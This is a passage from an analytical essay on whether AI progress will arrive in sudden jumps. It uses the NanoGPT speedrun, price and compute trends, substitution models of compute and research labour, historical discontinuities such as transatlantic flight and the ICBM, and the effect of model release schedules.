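The NanoGPT speedrun shows what happens when all five premises hold. In this public contest, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, participants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as quickly as they can. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes by January 2025, a fifteenfold improvement. This took nineteen successive records, with an average speed-up of about 15% each. The largest single improvement made training about one and a half times faster.

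The original program therefore had a lot of slack, which participants used up quickly through many small improvements. At least one of these also worked at a much larger scale. The Chinese lab Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon, a training method from the speedrun. But the rules of the contest almost guarantee gradual progress, because everyone can see the best program so far, an attempt costs very little, and even a tiny improvement counts as a record. The speedrun is good evidence that visible slack disappears in small steps, but it provides almost none about slack that nobody has noticed.

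Prices provide evidence about AI on a commercial scale. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*, and found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

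If the decline were perfectly even, a 13-fold annual fall would be a drop of about 19% every month. Such a rapid, steady decline would fit the claim that developers put improvements to use soon after they find them. But an annual average can't show whether the decline was even, and one of Epoch AI's examples suggests that it sometimes isn't. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while a rate of 13-fold a year would produce about a 47-fold drop over 18 months. Prices also reflect chip costs and profit margins, so the effects of a price war could be mistaken for a technical advance.

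The computation needed to develop a model is closer to what matters for an overhang. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that new training techniques and better data cut it by about a factor of three each year. Individual models can save much more. The Chinese company DeepSeek, helped by three techniques, trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computation used for Llama 3, the next best model that anyone could download. At threefold a year, a tenfold saving is again about 2.1 years of progress.

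The whole field may not have jumped by that amount. The comparison covers only downloadable models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish enough about their training to show whether they had already made similar efficiency gains. Llama 3 may also have been inefficient for its time. If either is true, DeepSeek was catching up with what others could already do, and outsiders saw a leap because they could see only part of the field.

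### Which premises hold in 2026

Chips are the most visible kind of slack, but little of the installed stock seems to be idle, unlike in the old picture of a hardware overhang. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips was still outstripping supply. Rents for the H100 also rose during 2026, although Nvidia introduced the chip in 2022 and has since released much better ones. Rents for an ageing chip normally fall as newer chips arrive, so if customers are paying more for it, they probably have no cheaper alternative.

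A busy chip can still contain slack, however. High rents are evidence of demand for chips, but they don't measure how much more capability better software could get out of them. In terms of the earlier model, nearly all of H may be in use while k, the amount that the best software can exploit well, remains far below it. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could train a human-level system, the fully rented data centres of 2026 contain an enormous overhang that prices don't reflect. The visibility premise therefore holds for chips and published methods, but fails for algorithms that nobody has found or that one lab keeps to itself.

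Many actors can use the visible slack, including several American companies and their Chinese rivals, but far fewer can afford to compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A handful of rivals may be enough to use up the slack gradually, since a firm that leaves a known improvement unused risks losing customers to one that doesn't. But one firm can make an unexpected discovery on its own, and when there are fewer firms, a competitor is less likely to be close behind.

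Spending on this scale is some evidence for Christiano's view. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that observers should start to lean slightly towards that view if a single project to build human-level AI passed $50 billion. Anthropic's computing bill was running at close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, which would take it past $50 billion in about two months, although it covers much more than one project. Fourfold growth is also well short of the tenfold increase in one year that Christiano said would worry him.

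The premise that partial use is profitable looks strongest. Companies sell models at many levels of ability and price, and a model that does part of a job can still save its users time. The premise could fail for an ability that is worthless until it is nearly complete, as in the gun example. Whether investment can be divided depends on the purchase. A developer can rent one more chip for an hour, but a frontier training run is a single large commitment, and a lab can't release a model it hasn't finished training.

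The last premise is already false in some cases. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, and the chip shortage prevents some investors with enough money from getting hardware. If the shortage ends because factories gradually produce more chips, those investors should spend their money gradually too. But a government can lift a legal limit in a day, after developers have had years to prepare.

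## When the binding constraint changes

Lifting a legal limit, or ending any other shortage, raises output only until something else runs short. Suppose a lab has enough chips to support 100 units of capability, but only enough good training data to support 10. If neither input can stand in for the other, economists call them perfect complements, and

output = min(aX, bY)

where X and Y are the amounts of the two inputs, and a and b are the output that one unit of each can support. The chips (aX) stay at 100 while the lab triples its data (bY) every year:

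| Year | Output the chips could support | Output the data could support | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 270 | 100 |

Output triples twice and then grows by only 11%, because chips have become the binding constraint. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected output of 270 in year 3, and would have expected the actual year 3 output almost a year earlier.

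Now suppose the data jumps from 10 to 270 in the first year. Output reaches 100 when a tripling trend predicted 30, which puts it 1.1 years ahead of the trend. The lab can't yet use the rest of the data, so it now has an overhang of data instead of chips. Output would have risen further only if the chips had increased too.

A change of constraint causes a jump only if the scarce input rises in one step or passes a threshold below which the other inputs have no effect. New hardware that suddenly lets developers build much larger models would be such a step, and it may have contributed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

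In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI's contributions to AI research to run into new limits in this way. In one of their models, training requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially takes half the computation, reducing the computation for the one AI can improve by a factor of 100 cuts the total by just under half. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

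Good algorithms can also go unused for lack of computing power, because some of them help large training runs much more than small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a world in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. Suppose A is 9, and T starts at 1 and triples every year. Capability goes from 1 to 9 to 81, and then only to 243, because in the last year the algorithms became the constraint. If someone had raised A from 9 to 900 at the start, capability would not have changed that day. The discovery would have allowed ninefold annual growth to continue for longer, with the supply of new chips still setting the pace.

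Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from scaling up a handful of such algorithms. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. Cunningham and colleagues think a long shortage of chips could lead researchers to find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

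### How easily one input can replace another

If researchers can adapt like this, the inputs are not perfect complements. Economists often describe the cases in between with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

output = [αX^ρ + (1 − α)Y^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is the weight on input X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the price of Y relative to X leads a firm that minimizes its costs to use about 2% more X per unit of Y. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the min formula. At σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, X^α × Y^(1 − α), and as σ grows very large, output approaches a weighted average of the inputs.

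Easy substitution makes jumps smaller. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, X is 100, and Y leaps from 10 to 100:

| σ | Output before | Output after | Gain | Years of progress, if output triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 | 100 | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 100 | 5.5-fold | 1.6 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 3.2-fold | 1.0 |
| 2 | 43 | 100 | 2.3-fold | 0.8 |
| Very large | 55 | 100 | 1.8-fold | 0.5 |

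Output ends at 100 in every row. It starts higher where substitution is easy, because the firm was already using its plentiful input to make up for the scarce one. Output therefore rises less when the scarce input increases.

Substitution also affects how far output can rise if only one input keeps growing. When σ is below 1, the fixed input imposes a ceiling. With equal weights and both inputs starting at the same level, unlimited growth in one of them can raise output at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 32-fold if σ is 0.83, and about 1,000-fold if σ is 0.91. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above. A small error in measuring σ can therefore greatly change a long-range forecast.

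### Compute and research labour

The most disputed use of this formula is in AI research, where the inputs are researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, labour would suddenly be plentiful, and computing power might become the binding constraint.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument from Epoch AI, which took its estimate of σ from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster without more chips.

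Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling. Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. These estimates also cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

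A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase how many of these can be run. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run far fewer such experiments at the end of it than at the start, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence that a shortage of these experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, though it can't rule out a limit that would appear only with far more labour.

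Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means σ is between 0.83 and 1. It considers differences within this range unimportant in the early stages, but they aren't negligible. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 10 times faster at the low end of the range and 32 times faster at the high end.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the labs' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values,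 but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and labour perfect complements.

The results differ because operations became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Neither result is very solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computation and assumed it was a third of training computation at every lab and in every year. The exact fraction doesn't matter for σ, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which shows how uncertain these quantities are.

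One of Whitfill and Wu's checks also weakens the optimistic result. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the outcome as qualitatively similar, but the change turns the inputs from substitutes into complements. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, which still leaves room for a great deal of acceleration.

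The dispute remained open in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, or at least ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice as much of either. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also find the evidence mixed. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs or researchers can learn enough from small ones.

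Small tests of AI models doing research show that thinking can substitute for experiments to some extent. One setup in *TasteVal* (2026) required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. Across four setups, the more text the model produced, the larger the efficiency gain from its research, so more thinking seems to have got more out of the experiments.

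*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that moving an AI research agent to much better chips slightly lowered the average score an automated reviewer gave its papers, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's weakness was designing experiments, so the better chips only added spare capacity. Extra AI labour can also stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no more progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

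None of these tests involved frontier-sized experiments, where the disagreement is greatest. Forethought interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but still thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. Such a speed-up would produce a jump only if the extra labour also released a stock of improvements all at once.

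### Crossing the Atlantic

A threshold can produce a much larger jump than a shortage that eases gradually. Steamships began regular transatlantic passenger service in the late 1830s. According to Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, technical improvements cut the crossing from more than ten days to about six by the 1870s. Ships kept getting slightly faster into the twentieth century. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that this increase in speed was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

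Planes gained speed gradually before they first crossed the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Planes gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but none of the added speed counted towards the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross, when all of it counted at once.

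Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of planes separately could have predicted this. Planes' speed advantage over ships was growing, and their range was approaching 1,600 miles. The exact date was harder to predict. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing but suspended it during the First World War, so several teams were ready to try when the war ended.

The first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, made an even larger jump in August 1957. It cut the shortest time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile's speed at around 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

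In this case, physics ruled out a slow first version. A plane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and has to be thrown hard enough to reach the other side. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the horizontal speed it needs is

speed = √(g × distance ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, the answer is about 7,000 knots, some 24 times faster than the record-holding plane in AI Impacts' data. A missile slow enough to keep the jump under 100 years would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

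The jump might still not have happened if planes had improved as quickly as rockets. But as Grace observes, someone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have forecast that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets reached intercontinental range. The formula would have given a minimum size for the jump years in advance. A forecaster who looked only at the record for crossing the Atlantic would not have seen the jump coming, because rockets did not appear in that record until 1957.

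Flight time stopped being the main constraint almost immediately. According to the trade site New Space Economy, the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. A commander who had not prepared one in advance might have waited longer for it than for a bomber ready to take off.

### When every step has to succeed

Long AI tasks, like the 500-step job described earlier, can hide progress in the same way. If any error again ruins the task and errors are independent, the chances of completing 100 steps are:

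| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Moving from 95% to 99% reliability per step makes the whole task about 60 times more likely to succeed, but the change need not be sudden. If developers start at 95% and halve the error rate every year, success on the whole task goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% over four years. Success rises quickly but passes through every intermediate level, and anyone who tracks errors per step can predict the rise, much as an observer could have predicted the transatlantic flight from the range of planes. The newsletter Interconnects forecasts that within a few years AI will be 95% reliable at many things that used to work 1–5% of the time. For a 100-step task, errors per step would have to fall by a factor of about 60 to 90, or roughly six halvings.

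A real jump is possible if the error rate itself falls all at once. Suppose developers add a program that catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. A system with 95% reliability per step now has 99.5%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 61% on the day they install the program. If errors had been halving every year, the same improvement would have taken 3.3 years, and no one could have foreseen the jump from past error rates.

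The calculation depends on errors being independent, but in practice they often aren't. A system may correct its own mistake ten steps later, or fail at the same difficult step every time, however reliable it is on the others. Forecasters therefore need to measure which steps fail as well as how many.

### Uneven skills

A job also requires several kinds of ability, and an AI system that lacks one of them can't replace a person even if it excels at the rest. By the time it reaches the minimum the job requires in its weakest skill, it may be far above human level in others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. When they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump as the cars become common.

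AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large discontinuities are rare. It adds that people can supply the skill a machine lacks, so the machine's strengths come into use early. For instance, drivers already let computers choose the route, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation.

AI Impacts acknowledges an important exception to the second reply, which is that a person can't match a machine's speed. If a computer could drive very fast but not safely, putting a human at the wheel would make the car safe only at speeds a human can handle.

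AI research could work this way. Suppose AI does 90% of a project's work 100 times faster than people can, and humans do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. The project goes only about 9 times faster. If AI then learns to do the last tenth equally quickly, the speed-up rises to 100 times, an elevenfold gain. But if the human share shrinks from 10% to 5%, then to 1%, and then to zero, the speed-up rises from 9 times to 17, then 50, then 100, and no single step is more than about threefold.

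Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) predicts something closer to the gradual version, because research consists of varied tasks that AI will learn at different times. Training a new leading model also takes about three months, so each improvement needs time to feed into the next. The transition could still take only months, and Forethought thinks it will probably be more sudden in software than in chipmaking, where many of the tasks are physical.

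The human share of research work can shrink quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But they also note that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI could finish in hours or days. If tasks like these hold up most projects, a model that can do them could speed up research far more than its average test score would suggest.

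## When several overhangs are released together

Suppose a lab gets ten times as many chips, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation, and better data that cut the requirement tenfold again. If the three gains are independent, effective compute rises by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000-fold. That sounds like far more than three separate improvements. But scores on scales such as the ECI rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

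log(10 × 10 × 10) = log 10 + log 10 + log 10

The third gain therefore adds as many points as the first. Based on Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slope that makes a tenfold increase worth about 15 ECI points. That is nearly the whole distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* put past growth in the effective compute of the largest training runs at about tenfold a year. On that trend, the gains look like this:

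| Tenfold gains released | Rise in effective compute | ECI points | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 100-fold | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 45 | 3 |

Gains that arrive a year apart continue the trend, but if they all arrive on the same day, three years of progress happen at once. The same release equals fewer years of progress when the trend is faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that software efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. If training computation also grows fourfold a year, the 1,000-fold release equals only 1.9 years of progress.

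A joint release is more sudden than separate ones only if the gains arrive close together, or if each gain is larger when the others are present. Timing alone can matter a great deal to people who test AI systems. Suppose a dangerous ability appears 40 ECI points above the current frontier. With separate releases, testers see systems at 15 and 30 points before they see one with the ability, but with a joint release, the first new system they see already has it.

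### What could make releases coincide

Unconnected releases rarely all coincide. If each of three releases is equally likely to happen at any time in a ten-year period, there is about a 3% chance that all three fall within twelve months of one another, and about a 49% chance that at least two do. Forecasters should therefore expect some double releases by chance, but a triple release would usually need a common cause.

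One AI success can be such a cause, because it persuades many people to invest at once. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a loop at OpenAI and Anthropic in which good models attract not only investment but also customers and talented staff, who help produce better models.

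Cunningham and colleagues model a similar loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more computation and data, which improve the AI further. They leave it out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. An investor can promise money in a day, but a lab may then wait months for chips and longer for a new data centre. Releases that start on the same day can therefore take effect at quite different times.

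AI that does research could also speed up several inputs at once. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives tentative growth rates for the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of the economy's tasks to being able to do all of them:

| Input | Past annual growth | Annual growth during the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.2-fold | 2-fold |
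| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Effective compute | 10-fold | 20-fold |

In the forecast, algorithms and hardware both improve faster, but spending growth slows as developers approach the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply. According to the slides, spending could instead speed up if powerful actors "wake up" to what AI could do for them. The forecast is still a change of rate, and the slides note that the model has no built-in discontinuities.

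### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that one gain can increase the value of another in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped its components for alternatives, one at a time. Most of the modern components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

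They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at many sizes up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The better level takes the Transformer roughly 27 times as much computation as the poorer one.

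The advantage grows because the Transformer's errors fall faster as computation increases. In each case, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If C is the computation used to train the Transformer, then

Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

which means that the advantage multiplies by about 2.4 whenever C grows tenfold. Consider a lab that trains LSTMs at the scale where a Transformer would be about 8 times more efficient. It could switch to Transformers, get 1,000 times more computation, or do both:

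| Change | Rise in effective compute | Equivalent number of tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 8-fold | 0.9 |
| 1,000 times the computation only | 1,000-fold | 3.0 |
| Both, if the gains were independent | 8,000-fold | 3.9 |
| Both, on the fitted curves | about 115,000-fold | 5.1 |

The two changes together achieve about 14 times more than the product of their separate effects. On a logarithmic scale, the separate effects add up to 3.9 tenfold gains, and releasing the changes together adds another 1.2, or about 30% more progress. Each change is useful without the other, which would not be true if they were perfect complements.

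Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computation used by leading models in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement since the LSTM. The Transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better division of computation between larger models and more training data contributed another 3.7-fold, a gain that also depends on scale. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

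These totals are much less certain than the results of the small experiments. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% can lower the total from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. The researchers also did not test different training data. Ho, of Epoch AI, criticizes both the extrapolation and the lack of data tests, and adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data explains that improvement more easily than algorithms that need scale.

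### Components that depend on one another

In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from four improvements to the Transformer and predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold. When they removed all four, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T.

A combined gain smaller than the product of the individual gains could mean that the improvements interfere with one another, but it could also mean that they depend on one another. This is because the researchers measured each gain by removing one component from a complete modern system. Suppose two changes triple efficiency together but do nothing separately. Removing either one loses the whole threefold gain, so multiplying the two losses predicts a ninefold improvement instead of a threefold one. A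 developer who has every component but one could therefore gain more from adding the last than from adding any of the others. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since another way of reading the training curves puts the combined gain at 2.7-fold, much closer to the prediction.

### Finding the algorithm late

If an algorithm's value grows with scale, discovering it later can produce a larger gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 response to this research, gives the example of an algorithm that would save a factor of 3 if someone found it today, but might save a factor of 100 if nobody found it until training runs were much larger. On a trend that triples every year, the early discovery is worth one year of progress and the late one 4.2 years.

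Forethought also points out that a larger gain is harder to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold, so someone would probably notice. This should limit how long such an overhang can grow, but only if someone tries the algorithm in a large enough run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. A lab that tests new ideas on small models first would discard them.

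It is unclear how common strongly scale-dependent algorithms are. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both of which grew with scale. It also expects reinforcement learning to work better on larger models, but knows of no conclusive evidence for this.

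*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, one of the original researchers, suggests the opposite. Gundlach analysed the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that efficiency at a fixed model size had improved by about 1.6 times a year since 2019. None of the speedrun's algorithms clearly showed strong scale dependence. The gains were similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger for the small ones. Gundlach also concedes that the earlier study had picked improvements that proved historically important, which favours those that work well at scale. If most improvements are like the speedrun's, releasing several together with more chips would bring little more than the sum of their separate effects, unless they included a rare new architecture like the Transformer.

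### Three changes at once in optical fibre

Optical fibre shows what can happen when a technology needs several changes before it can advance. Engineers measure a fibre link by multiplying the amount of data it can carry by the distance it can carry it. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, progress on this measure came in generations, each of which improved quickly and then levelled off. Most new generations needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at the same time. It arrived later than the earlier pattern suggested, then improved faster until it was back on the old trend.

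Simple probability explains why needing three changes causes a delay. Suppose each change takes researchers four years on average, and they are equally likely to succeed at any moment. If a generation needs one change, it arrives after four years on average. If it needs three, and researchers work on them in parallel, it has to wait for the slowest:

4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 7.3 years

Any change that researchers complete early brings no benefit until they complete the last one. We should therefore expect a stall followed by rapid growth, even if the researchers never work any faster.

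The rapid growth in the fibre data only made up for lost time, so it would count as little or no discontinuity under AI Impacts' rule for jumps.

### AlexNet

In 2012, AlexNet combined graphics chips designed for video games, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural-network methods that dated mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. These ingredients depended on one another. A network that large would have memorized a small set of photographs instead of learning to recognize new ones, and training it without graphics chips would have taken far too long.

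Yet Grace lists AlexNet among the cases where AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Another fall of 2.4 percentage points would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet achieved 16.4%, which put it about three years ahead of a linear trend, or four if errors fall by the same proportion each year. Both estimates are very rough because they extend a trend from only two data points.

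One reason the jump was not larger may be that the ingredients had not been available together for long. ImageNet dates only from 2009, so the combination had gone unused for about three years at most.

AlexNet also left plenty of room for gradual improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to match its performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

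### The boom after 2022

The AI boom that followed ChatGPT drew on a larger set of unused resources. Second Thoughts lists several that were ready before November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to chips for AI. Huge amounts of text already existed in digital form. Most office work had moved from paper to computers, where an AI system could do it without a robot.

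Digital text made it possible to train the models, computerized office work gave customers a reason to pay for them, and the factories could then supply the chips. These resources did not simply multiply one another, since more text does not produce more chips and computerized offices do not make training more efficient. ChatGPT was a shared trigger for using all three, but they could not all expand at the same speed.

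Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold from the beginning of 2022 to spring 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the article's own doubling time of seven months, which would give about 170-fold growth. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth also gives almost 170-fold. The 1,000-fold figure may come from adding up chip sales from early 2022, when Epoch AI's sales table starts. That total would leave out all older chips and make the starting stock look far too small.

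On either figure, capacity grew very quickly without a jump. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is about 10% a month, and even 1,000-fold over this period would be about 14% a month. The fastest-growing part of the market also passed through intermediate levels. These are Epoch AI's estimates of how many H100s and closely related H200s Nvidia sold around the time of ChatGPT's release:

| Quarter | Chips sold |
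|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2022 | 32,000 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 57,000 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 151,000 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 260,000 |
| Last quarter of 2023 | 422,000 |

Sales rose 13-fold in a year, but never by more than about 2.7-fold from one quarter to the next. Demand could change almost overnight, but Nvidia and its suppliers needed time to build the chips, so the supply of hardware determined the speed of the whole boom.

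Total capacity is only an input, so it can't show whether any particular model was a jump in capability. It does show that a common trigger and a large stock of ready resources may not produce a sudden rise when one of those resources takes time to convert. Second Thoughts predicts that even this fast growth will become unsustainable by about 2030, when AI will be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, leaving few other factories to convert.

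## Large training runs and separate model generations

A lab decides in advance how large a training run will be, reserves the hardware and trains the model for weeks or months. Customers can't use the new model until it is finished, so the frontier advances only when a model is released, even if the supply of chips and other resources grows every day.

The clusters that labs train on also come in large units. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

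| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to pay for roughly tenfold expansions and check the returns after each. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but nobody knows what it would earn, and the second phase of Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold expansion equals 1.4 years of growth and a thousandfold expansion equals 4.3 years.

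### The size of a normal step

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year and a lab releases a new model every t years, then

step size = g^t

At tenfold annual growth, and with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold gain is worth about 15 ECI points, the steps are:

| Time between models | Rise in effective compute | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 3.8 |
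| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 15 |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 30 |

Each of these steps is on trend. If a lab waits two years and then releases a model with 100 times the effective compute, the model matches what tenfold annual growth predicts for that date, so the years-early formula gives zero. The wait still matters to people who test AI systems, because they would see nothing new for two years and then a 30-point rise, although they could have estimated its size in advance.

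Competition makes the steps smaller. If four equally advanced labs each release one model a year, spaced evenly, the frontier moves every three months and the typical step falls from 10-fold to 1.8-fold. This works only if the labs are close in capability. Suppose two labs each release a model every six months, with their releases three months apart. If they are equally advanced, each release moves the frontier by three months' progress. If the second lab is two months behind, its models add only one month's progress and the leader's models add five. If it is three or more months behind, its models never advance the frontier, and each of the leader's releases adds the full six months.

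Anthropic's releases in 2026 came much closer together than that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December, gives the models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | Rise | Rise at an even pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
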